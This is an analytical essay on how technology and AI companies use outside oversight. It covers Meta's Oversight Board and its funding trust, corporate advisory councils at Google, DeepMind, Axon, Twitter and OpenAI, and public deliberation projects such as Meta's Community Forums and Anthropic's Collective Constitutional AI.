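Meta is the only contributor to the trust. Its commitments have shrunk:

| Announced | What Meta committed |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | $130 million to start the trust |
| 2022 | $150 million more |
| 2024 | At least $30 million a year for three years |
| May 2026 | A top-up reported at $13 million, to keep the Board running through 2028 |

The last figure comes from MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, which cites Reuters. It is less than half the annual funding planned under the 2024 commitment. Tolomia adds that by late May the Board had received only half of its 2028 funding, which was already smaller than before.

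The published totals are hard to reconcile. The first two grants alone total $280 million, but Tolomia reports that the Board had received "over $280 million" in all. Either that figure excludes some of the later money or Meta had paid very little of it by then.

The Board and the press describe Meta's support very differently. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, co-chair Paolo Carozza thanked Meta for its leadership and said the company would keep referring difficult cases. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might end funding after that. It also reports that staff were expecting another round of layoffs and that Meta was sending the Board fewer cases and policy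 questions.

Platformer's sources attribute this to tighter budgets, as Meta spends heavily on AI, and to shifting priorities. Punishment for the Board's sharp criticism of Meta's new content policies in April 2025 is another possible explanation, but it does not fit the earlier record very well. Meta gave its $150 million in 2022, after the Board had rebuked the company over its suspension of Donald Trump and complained that it was withholding information.

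Outsiders cannot determine the motive, and it may not matter much. The members are negotiating with Meta over the Board's survival while judging Meta's decisions. The founding member who wrote in Just Security says the dependence on Meta has not compromised the Board's independence, and the Board's public criticism of the company supports that. But a body can also lose its independence by running out of staff, even if its members are willing to criticize the company.

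### What "irrevocable" covers

Both Meta and the Board emphasise that the money goes into an irrevocable trust. Under the trust agreement, Meta cannot take back what it has given, so it cannot punish the Board for a ruling it dislikes by withdrawing the money. The trustees can spend it only on the trust's purpose. If they decide that the purpose has become impossible, whatever is left goes to organisations that protect free expression, which Meta and the trustees choose together.

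The protection does not cover money that Meta has yet to pay. The trustees can recommend that Meta add more, but Meta can ignore them in its "sole and absolute discretion". The one small exception is that Meta must cover certain insurance premiums if the trust runs short.

Meta also limits how the trustees can use the money they already have. They need its consent to form another company, move funds to a similar trust or amend the agreement. The trust's purpose is broad enough to cover other online platforms. But Tolomia, citing Engadget, reports that Meta did not move forward with the Board's plan to work with AI companies, which would have required changes to the Board's legal documents.

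A much larger gift at the start would have avoided most of this. If the trust could safely spend 4% of its assets each year, it would need $750 million to pay out $30 million a year indefinitely. That is more than two and a half times Meta's first two grants combined.

### Trump's suspension

Three episodes show the limits of the Board's power. In Donald Trump's case, the Board had authority over the decision but returned the hardest part of it to the company.

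Facebook suspended Trump's accounts indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters stormed the US Capitol, and referred the case to the Board two weeks later. The Board received more than 9,000 public comments. On 5 May it upheld the suspension but objected to the indefinite length, because Facebook's rules contained no such penalty. It accused Facebook of trying to "avoid its responsibilities" by imposing a vague penalty and then asking the Board to resolve the case, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. In June Facebook set the suspension at two years, and it restored Trump's accounts in early 2023.

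The ruling required Facebook to replace its indefinite ban with a fixed one and write down how it would treat public figures during unrest. It left Facebook to decide when the former president could return.

The case also showed that the company can withhold information from the Board. Facebook refused to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions, including some about whether its design had made Trump's posts more visible. The bylaws permit such refusals if Meta decides that the information is not reasonably required. A body that reviews an AI developer would face the same problem if the developer could decide which test results were relevant.

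### The cross-check programme

Meta's cross-check system gives some accounts extra review before the company removes their posts. Facebook had told the Board that the system affected only a small number of decisions. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from leaked documents, that the program had covered 5.8 million users in 2020. The Board said publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. The company then asked the Board how to balance fair and objective rules against the need for flexibility and context (Meta, 2021).

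In a harsh opinion in December 2022, the Board found that a programme Meta had described as a way to protect important speech seemed to be built more around business interests. The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta accepted most of them at least in part, but refused to publicly label the politicians and business partners who got this protection.

This was probably the Board's most valuable work on Meta's systems, and it depended on a leak. Members had been ruling on cases for months without knowing how large the programme was.

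The opinion did not settle the matter. In October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, Meta wrongly removed accounts belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement. It also restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. Four years after the Board had advised Meta on who should be in the cross-check programme, its co-chairs said in a press statement that it "remains unclear" why the programme had not covered No Kings (Oversight Board, 2026).

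### The end of American fact-checking

In January 2025 Meta stopped using independent fact-checkers in the United States. It also relaxed its rules on hate speech and stopped actively looking for many kinds of violations, acting on them only after a user reported them, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*. Meta did not consult the Board before making these changes, which may be the largest to its content policies since the Board began.

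The charter did not require Meta to consult the Board. The Board can advise on a general policy when Meta requests it or when a case raises the issue, but it has no right to see a policy in advance or to delay it. In a set of rulings that April, after the new policies had taken effect, the Board complained that Meta had announced them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" (quoted in The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*).

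Later in 2025 Meta did consult the Board about Community Notes, a system in which users add context to each other's posts. Meta asked what it should consider when expanding the system abroad, well after it had chosen to replace fact-checkers with Community Notes in the United States. In September 2026 the company planned tests in 16 Latin American countries. The German site FinanzNachrichten (2026) reported that the Board saw benefits for free expression but warned about the risks of dropping independent fact-checks.

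There is a case for Meta's freedom here, since shareholders and regulators hold the company responsible for its policies, and it would be odd to give 20 unelected experts a veto over how billions of people talk to each other. A duty to consult would be easier to defend than a veto. Meta could still have ended fact-checking, but only after hearing the objections.

### Douek's criticism and some replies

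Douek, a law professor at Stanford, thinks the Board has proved its early critics partly wrong. Many expected it to be useless, and she quotes descriptions such as "toothless" and "dysfunctional by design". In her view, the Board has become meaningfully independent, revealed some of Meta's hidden processes, and won reforms that activists had sought for years.

She herself argues that the Board applies international human rights law without explaining how rules written to restrain governments should apply to a company. She also objects that it measures success by whether Meta carried out its recommendations, rather than whether people's lives online improved. And she thinks it avoids final answers in the hard cases it exists to resolve.

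The Trump ruling seems to fit the last complaint, but the Board has a decent defence. If it had invented a penalty, Meta could have kept acting without rules and sending the awkward cases to someone else. A reviewer can reasonably insist that the company write a rule and follow it.

The complaint about thin reasoning is harder to answer. The procedure may be part of the cause, since panels aim for consensus and every draft then goes to the whole Board. Twenty people from seven regions can agree to keep a post up much more easily than they can agree on a theory of free speech.

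Douek's broader worry is that people who want oversight tend to reward a body for looking like a court, with panels and written opinions, and pay less attention to what it achieves. The Board has earned that kind of respect, and newspapers report its decisions much as they report judges' rulings. But that respect did not lead Meta to consult the Board in January 2025, nor did it protect the Board's budget in 2026.

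Kate Klonick, a law professor who observed Facebook's employees as they designed the Board, was more hopeful. In the *Yale Law Journal* in 2020, she argued that the Board could set a precedent for giving users a role in governing private platforms and a right to some kind of procedure when platforms moderate their posts. The European Union has since enacted a version of that right.

### What law adds: Appeals Centre Europe

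The EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute over a platform's content decision to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, opened in Dublin in late 2024 and initially handled disputes about Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Ireland's media regulator certified it, and the Oversight Board's trust gave it a start-up grant. The trust's purpose includes supporting structures that arise under such laws.

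An eligible user in the EU can expect the Centre to decide her own dispute, normally within 90 days, whereas the Oversight Board picks a few cases that might set an example. She pays little or nothing, and the platform bears the fees if she wins. She has to cover the platform's costs only if she loses and acted in obvious bad faith.

Although the Centre is certified under the Act, its rulings are weaker than the Oversight Board's. The Act requires platforms to engage with certified bodies in good faith but does not let those bodies impose a binding settlement. A platform can therefore disregard the Centre's decision about a post, whereas Meta has promised to obey the Board. The Centre also handles disputes one at a time, and the Act gives it no equivalent of the Board's recommendations, which Meta must answer in public.

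The law mainly gives the body permanence. A regulator checks that the body is independent of the platforms, including financially, and can withdraw its certificate if it stops meeting the conditions. Case fees fund the body, so its survival doesn't depend on one company's yearly funding decision. But because users choose which certified body to go to, one that needs more cases has a reason to please them.

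Meta could close the Oversight Board after 2028 by no longer funding it. But unless European legislators change the law, Meta must deal with certified dispute bodies for as long as it offers Facebook in Europe.

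## Advisory councils that the company appoints

Most technology companies that ask outsiders for advice promise much less than Meta, which has promised to obey its Oversight Board on individual posts. In the usual arrangement, managers pick the members of an advisory council, decide what to show them and hear their views in private. The company has no duty to respond to the advice and can close the council whenever it likes.

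Companies have reasonable grounds for appointing their own advisory councils. Executives can describe an unfinished product to a small private group with little risk of a leak to the press, and a busy psychiatrist who would decline a director's legal duties may accept four meetings a year. But the company gives up very little by appointing a council, so the council's existence is weak evidence that the company intends to listen to it.

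### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) to advise it on hard ethical questions about AI. The eight members included a philosopher, a privacy economist and a former US deputy secretary of state. Google promised four meetings that year and a published summary of the discussions (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*).

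The council never met. Within a week the economist, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew, saying the council was not the "right forum" for the work, Mobile World Live reported. Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on gay and transgender people and on immigration. Google closed the council on 4 April.

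Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist and member of Google's ATEAC, thought the end of the council was a real loss. In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) explains that the council was going to spend a whole day testing Google's draft policy on face recognition. Google had told members that it wanted blunt people who knew things it did not, and that none of them was there to represent a particular group.

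In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University complained that Google had announced the council's members without explaining how it chose them. Outsiders therefore had to guess, and many took James's seat as a sign of whose opinions Google respected. Raicu also doubted that four meetings a year could change the course of any product. In the same article, Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted the council to be able to reject projects.

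The employees ended up with far more influence over the council than the council ever had over Google.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, had already tried a much more generous arrangement. In 2016 it set up a health division, whose main product was Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to patients with acute kidney injury. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, personally chose nine Independent Reviewers to scrutinise the division.

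The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described its access as "almost unfettered". Its members signed no non-disclosure agreements, set their own agenda and could talk freely to journalists. DeepMind required only an annual report. The company gave the panel £50,000 a year, which it could spend on any outside expert without asking permission. The panel spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to cover the difference.

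The money paid for a security audit, which found ten minor weaknesses and one of medium severity. It also paid for a legal opinion on the division's biggest controversy. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test Streams. The lawyer concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf, which left the hospital legally responsible. The UK's Information Commissioner ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken data protection law.

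The privacy campaigners at medConfidential mocked the reviewers' report as an attempt at an alibi for DeepMind. That seems a little unfair, since the regulator also treated the hospital as the responsible party. However, according to Quartz, reviewer Eileen Burbidge said the panel had not discussed with DeepMind how its plans for the Royal Free had changed over time. That omission limited the value of the panel's access to documents.

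DeepMind publicly answered the report section by section. In DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), it promised to publish all its future contracts with the National Health Service (NHS) and to fix the security problems. It also agreed to pay each reviewer £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a part-time NHS director. The total for nine reviewers, about £55,000 a year, was more than the panel's original budget.

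The next report, by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), found the biggest improvement in how the company involved patients, an area the first report had criticised. By then, DeepMind had started a user group of more than 50 patients and carers. The reviewers probably deserve some of the credit, but the Royal Free scandal had also embarrassed DeepMind into admitting that it had neglected patients.

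DeepMind conceded less on the panel's own independence. The reviewers asked for staggered three-year terms, and the company agreed in 2017. But the rules the two sides settled on a year later set one-year appointments, with a suggested stay of up to three years. DeepMind's head of applied AI kept the final say over new members, and the company got at least five working days' notice before the panel published anything outside its annual report.

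In 2018, the reviewers asked what would stop DeepMind Health from breaking a promise if Alphabet, the parent company of both DeepMind and Google, told it to, or if a new chief executive wanted to. They recommended that DeepMind find a way to make its public commitments hold in either case.

Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018), in *Scaling Streams with Google*, announced that the Streams team would join Google. The reviewers had predicted the problem almost exactly but could do nothing about it. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reports that DeepMind said it would scrap the panel, at least in its current form, because a body focused on Britain was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* adds that members had questioned their access to information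 and the force of their recommendations. Medical Device Network reported that Google announced no plans to create a similar panel or to publish its NHS contracts as DeepMind had done.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Its members included academics, civil liberties experts and former police officers, and they could publish their reports. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, partly because it made more mistakes with women and people of colour. Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being.

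This is one of the clearest cases of a company taking advice that might cost it money. But the cost was probably modest, because a few months later California banned face recognition on police body cameras for three years. The decision did not last. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras that looked for the faces of about 7,000 people on a watch list.

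Axon's advisory board spent more than a year discussing whether police should have drones armed with Tasers, and in the spring of 2022 it voted eight to four against even a limited trial. In May, a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools, a use the board had never reviewed. Most of the board's members later left.

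The board objected in public on the same day. Axon paused the project on 5 June, after some members had told it they were leaving, and nine announced their resignations the next day. Only eight members had voted against the police trial, so the dispute seems to have been at least partly about how Axon treated its advisers. The resignations may well have helped stop the drones, but the plan also drew much criticism from people who had never heard of the board.

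### Twitter's Trust and Safety Council

Twitter created its Trust and Safety Council in 2016 with about 40 organisations and experts, and it later grew to around 100. Members advised the company on problems such as harassment, suicide and the sexual exploitation of children, but made no decisions about particular posts. They mostly gave their advice in private, so it is hard to trace what Twitter did with it. In 2019, *Wired* reported that some members had written to the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, to complain that the company was ignoring them.

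Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On 8 December, three members of its Trust and Safety Council resigned, saying publicly that users were becoming less safe. Musk replied by accusing the council of having failed to act on child exploitation, although its role was only to advise. On 12 December, shortly before the remaining members were due to meet company staff online, Twitter dissolved the council by email. The company thanked the members and said the council was not the best way to get outside views.

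### OpenAI's council and the adult mode

OpenAI announced its council on 14 October 2025. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says that the members, mostly researchers in psychology, mental health and child development, will ask questions, give advice and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI acknowledged the limits of the council's power: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

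Hours later, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote online that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to verified adults. His staff had no warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*.

When OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, the members reportedly all opposed it. They thought that AI erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find a way to use it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". It is unclear whether the council took a formal vote. OpenAI had already told the members that it planned to go ahead.

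OpenAI nevertheless kept delaying the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode, which it had planned first for December 2025 and then for early 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that the company postponed it again at the start of March to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". Those priorities included making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personalised, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026), and OpenAI still intended to release the adult mode eventually.

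Later that month OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely, saying it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper.

So the council opposed the feature and the feature did not appear. The trouble with giving the council credit is that so many other people had objected, as The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes:

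| Who | Objection or problem |
| --- | --- |
| The council | Emotional dependence, and access by children |
| Engineers | Models trained on sexual material also described illegal acts, which were hard to filter out |
| Other employees | The feature did not seem to serve OpenAI's mission |
| Investors | A risk to the company's reputation for a "relatively small upside" |

At one point, OpenAI's age checks also mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT every week, that could have let through as many as 12 million. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system is perfect. Meanwhile, at least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) adds that investors became alarmed after Grok, the chatbot of rival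 company xAI, produced illegal sexual images of children.

The council clearly did not persuade OpenAI in January, because the company kept working on the feature. OpenAI later cited emotional attachment as a reason for shelving it. This is the best sign of the council's later influence, because the council had raised that worry and OpenAI had not mentioned it when announcing the delay at the start of March. But the lawsuits raised the same worry and were much more expensive for OpenAI. The *Wall Street Journal* also made the council's opposition public in March, so the leak may have put more pressure on OpenAI than the private advice did. Outsiders cannot separate these causes without OpenAI's internal records.

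The council may have more effect on details. OpenAI says it consulted individual members before the council formally existed, and that they helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also credits work with the council and a separate network of doctors for a feature that lets an adult user name someone ChatGPT can notify if the user seems to need support. These accounts come from OpenAI itself, but they are believable because the advice helped the company do things it already wanted to do.

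It is also not obvious that OpenAI should have followed the council's advice. Altman defended the adult mode by writing that the company was not "the elected moral police of the world", and the council was also unelected. Its members know a lot about mental health, but they do not represent the adults who wanted the feature. Their advice was stronger on what the product might do to vulnerable people than on how much freedom everyone else should have.

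The council still seems to exist. OpenAI named six initial members in its announcement, and journalists counted eight in March 2026. *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* (Langreo, 2026) reports that Mathilde Cerioli, one of the original six, spoke at an OpenAI event about teenagers in October.

### OpenAI's nonprofit commission

OpenAI has also used a temporary body to consult people other than the usual experts. In April 2025, while it was trying to restructure, it appointed a commission to advise on the future of its non-profit. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to California governors, led the commission, and its other members included the farmworkers' leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a former head of a large health charity who later joined the well-being council. The commission held listening sessions and heard from hundreds of people in charities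 and community groups, mainly in California.

In its July report, the commission argued that AI was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern, so the non-profit should stay in control. It also wanted the non-profit to receive substantial funding soon and to give communities a real part in its work.

The restructuring that October matched the commission's first recommendation, but OpenAI had already agreed to that change in May, two months before the report. The commission could have influenced that decision during its sessions, though the attorneys general of California and Delaware had much more leverage.

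OpenAI's actions matched the commission's recommendations more closely on money. It responded within days by announcing a $50 million fund for charities and community groups, which it linked to the commission's work. The fund was equal to less than 0.05% of the non-profit's stake in the restructured company, which was worth about $130 billion. The commission got the least on participation. Community groups could apply for grants, but they got no seats on the non-profit's board and no vote on its members.

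The commission's hearings reached people whom OpenAI would not normally meet, and its published report lets anyone make this comparison. But OpenAI set the subject, and the commission finished its work before the final terms came out, so its members could not resign in protest over them.

### Resignation as a sanction

Members of an advisory council cannot veto a product or dismiss an executive. Usually they can punish the company only by resigning and saying why. The company then loses the endorsement their membership implied, and outsiders learn that something has gone wrong.

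A resignation works best when the company needs the approval of people who will notice. Axon sells to police departments, whose budgets depend on elected politicians, and a public rebuke from former police officers and civil liberties experts gives those politicians a reason to hesitate. Three resignations put almost no pressure on Musk, who had already dismissed about half of Twitter's staff and regarded the old safety advisers as part of the problem.

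The number and timing of resignations also matter. A company can attribute one resignation to a busy schedule or a personal disagreement, but it is much harder to explain nine on the same day that way. Members who resign before a launch can still affect it. They also need to be free to explain why they resigned, since a member bound by a confidentiality agreement may be able to say only that she has left.

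A member can resign only once. Afterwards she no longer sees the company's plans and can criticize it only as an outsider. The company can replace her with someone easier to please or leave her seat empty. Axon set up a new advisory council later in 2022, and when the company returned to face recognition, the people who had resigned had to object from outside.

A member can resign only once, so sensible members save resignation for something terrible. The company can then ignore them on many moderately important questions, as long as none is worth leaving over. Members give up less by threatening to resign, and a threat can work more than once, but an executive who hears it repeatedly will stop believing it. When members do leave, those who remain are probably the ones who objected least, so the council is likely to become more agreeable just after the company has behaved badly.

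### Publication, access and fixed terms

A right to publish lets members criticise the company publicly without resigning, as DeepMind's reviewers could. If OpenAI's council had been able to publish its objections to the adult mode in January, outsiders would not have needed a leak to learn of them, and they could have compared the advice with what OpenAI did next. Executives might share less with advisers who can publish, but the five days' notice DeepMind received was a reasonable way to limit the damage, because it gave the company time to reply without letting it block the criticism.

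Access to a company's plans matters most before the company has committed to them. Axon's board had studied police drones for more than a year, but that did not help when the chief executive announced a different product for schools. OpenAI's council heard about the adult mode after Altman had promised it to the public. In both cases, a right to see the plan before the announcement would have helped more than another meeting afterwards, because executives find it much easier to drop an idea they have not announced.

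Fixed terms can stop a company from replacing its critics at the end of the year, but they do not stop it from abolishing the council. Three new reviewers had just joined DeepMind's panel in June 2018, and by November the company had announced that it would scrap the panel, regardless of how long they had left to serve. To prevent that, DeepMind would have needed to sign a contract that also bound whoever took over the business, and to set aside money in advance to pay the reviewers until their terms ended.

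## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative forums run for technology companies

Advisory council members are usually experts, but AI developers have also asked ordinary people how their products should behave, through organised discussions and online surveys. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reviews projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Such projects have taught companies a good deal about public opinion, but outsiders can trace only a handful of product or rule changes to them.

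### How an assembly works

Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery and usually meet over several weekends. The question they consider is set before they meet, and its wording matters a great deal. Asking "Should a chatbot offer erotica to adults?" allows members to say no, while asking "What safeguards should a chatbot's adult mode have?" takes for granted that the company will launch one.

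Members first read briefing papers on the facts and the main options. They then hear from and question experts, campaigners and people the decision would affect. In a well-run assembly, people on opposing sides check the papers for bias, and members can ask for extra witnesses.

Members do much of their work in groups of seven to ten, where a facilitator encourages quiet members to speak and stops confident ones from dominating. The groups draft recommendations and merge the ones that overlap, and then the whole assembly votes. Many assemblies require a large majority, such as 75% or 80%.

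A deliberative poll has the same briefing, hearings and small groups as an assembly, but participants don't have to agree on anything. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, devised the method in the late 1980s. Participants fill in a questionnaire, discuss the subject for a day or two, and then fill in the questionnaire again. The result is an estimate of what the public would think if it had time to learn about the issue. Answering privately protects participants from group pressure, but they can only rate the proposals in front of them, whereas an assembly can write new ones.

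Online input without deliberation is quicker and cheaper. People vote on statements or rank a chatbot's answers at home, without having to hear a counter-argument. That is probably fine for deciding how formal a chatbot should sound, but it works less well when most of the harm from a choice would fall on people the voter has not thought about.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has used deliberation more than any other large AI developer. It calls its events Community Forums, and since late 2022 it has run them with Fishkin's lab:

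| Year | Subject | Where | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Climate misinformation | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | 257 |
| 2022 | Bullying and harassment in virtual worlds | 32 countries | More than 6,000 |
| 2023 | Principles for AI chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 |
| 2024 | AI agents and personalisation | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
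| 2025 | AI agents, with five other companies | India, United States | 503 |

For the 2023 online forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people, a third of whom said they were interested, according to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). The organisers invited 3,974 people, and 1,545 took part over a weekend in October. They considered 38 proposals on matters such as whether chatbots should imitate human emotion and whether people should be able to use them for romantic relationships. Software ran the small groups by managing the queue to speak, prompting people who had said nothing and intervening when somebody was rude.

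Participants became more positive about AI. The share who thought it had a good effect rose from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. But the discussions did not only promote the technology, since agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data also rose by more than 11 percentage points in both countries. The discussions may also have led some people to try chatbots, as the share who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar one rose by between 7 and 12 points in each country.

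A control group of 1,108 people answered both questionnaires without deliberating, which helps separate the effect of the discussions from that of the news. The comparison is imperfect because only 39% of the people invited to deliberate did so, while 74% of the control group finished the second survey. The people who spent a weekend deliberating were probably more interested in the subject.

Chang and colleagues' description of the participants as highly representative of their countries seems too generous. About 60% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar tool before the event. In Pew Research Center surveys, 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023 and 23% by February 2024. The organisers weighted the results by age, sex and education, but this cannot fully correct for an unusual interest in AI. Non-users were generally more cautious, and much less willing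 to let chatbots be offensive, so a panel with fewer users might have wanted stricter rules.

Meta attributes one product change to the forums. It says the discussions about virtual worlds played "a direct role" in its decision to give creators on Horizon, its virtual-reality platform, mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in public worlds. This is Meta's own account, and the company might have built the tool anyway, but it is a specific feature that addresses the problem participants discussed.

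The forums on AI have had no such visible effect. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) gave Meta's reasons for publishing the 2023 results, including to let other companies and governments use them. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to using public input was "very real". Meta promises to update its website periodically with each forum's effect on its decisions, but in March 2026, more than two years after the chatbot forum, its overview still mentioned only mute assist.

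### Six companies and one forum

In November 2025 the Stanford lab tried to expand the project beyond Meta. Cohere, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta in a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not take part. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance.

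According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive, low-risk tasks and wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if the agent needed the user's approval before finishing. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing them from location or language.

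The findings are useful, and the one about approval is precise enough to become a rule. PayPal could promise that no agent will complete a payment until the customer confirms it, and anyone with a PayPal account could check whether it kept that promise. Neither Stanford nor Meta mentions such a promise in its account. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of what the company was already focusing on. The lab planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

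### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on rules that the public had helped to write. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies how groups can govern technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, sex, income and region, leaving out people who had never read or talked about generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They did not talk to each other, so this was closer to an online consultation than to an assembly. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that training could not fulfil. One discarded statement said the AI should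 report illegal activity.

The researchers did not simply take the most popular statements. Polis sorts participants into groups who vote alike, and here it found two. For each statement $s$, the researchers estimated the chance that a random member of each group $g$ would agree, and multiplied the results:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s).$$

The group-aware consensus (GAC) score multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement. If two thirds of participants are in one group and 90% of them agree with a statement, but only 50% of the other group do, about 77% of all participants agree, yet the score is only $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. That put the cutoff at 0.723, so each statement they used had the support of at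 least 72% of each group.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. This is partly right, because the formula protects a minority only if Polis identifies it as a group. With two groups, a small religious community, for example, would be counted as part of one or the other.

#### Two sets of rules

The public's rules and Anthropic's shared about half their ideas. Anthropic had drawn on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the public's rules seem to have come mostly from people's own ideas. The public put more weight on objectivity, asking for answers "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". It also wanted responses that were easy to understand and adapted to people with disabilities. More than half of its rules encouraged good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's focused more on preventing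 bad behaviour.

Some of this reflects the researchers' choices. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them based directly on Anthropic's rules, and reworded the winning statements as instructions for training. But participants agreed surprisingly closely. On a scale where 0 means unanimity and 1 means an even split, the median statement scored 0.25.

#### Two models

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their rules:

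| Test | Public's rules | Anthropic's rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as people rated it | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as people rated it | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias, in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

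The ratings use the Elo system from chess. A gap of 22 points means people would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time, which is a very small difference. The paper labels that row "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, but raters were choosing the answer they preferred, so "harmlessness" makes more sense.

The improvement on bias was largest for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. The model with the public's rules gave answers 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it more often declined to give a political opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial model. It gave fuller answers to factual questions. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the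 landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's rules refused to answer.

Using the public's rules barely reduced the model's capability, which removes one excuse for not asking people. The experiment did not show that the model obeyed each rule. *C3AI* (2025) found that models trained this way followed rules against bad behaviour better than rules encouraging good behaviour. If that holds generally, it is harder to train models to follow the kind of rule the public prefers, which encourages good behaviour.

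The model was only for research, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this study, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution. Public input thus led directly to a working rule, though Anthropic chose which idea to adopt. Anthropic has since replaced the list of principles with a much longer document that its own staff mostly wrote, which makes the public's contribution harder to trace.

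### OpenAI's survey and the Model Spec

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments through a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which it announced in May 2023. It later gave ten teams $100,000 each. According to OODA Loop, the teams built tools ranging from video chat interfaces to platforms where a crowd could audit a model. The teams published their code, and in January 2024 OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to continue the work. The grants did not lead to any rule change that outsiders can identify.

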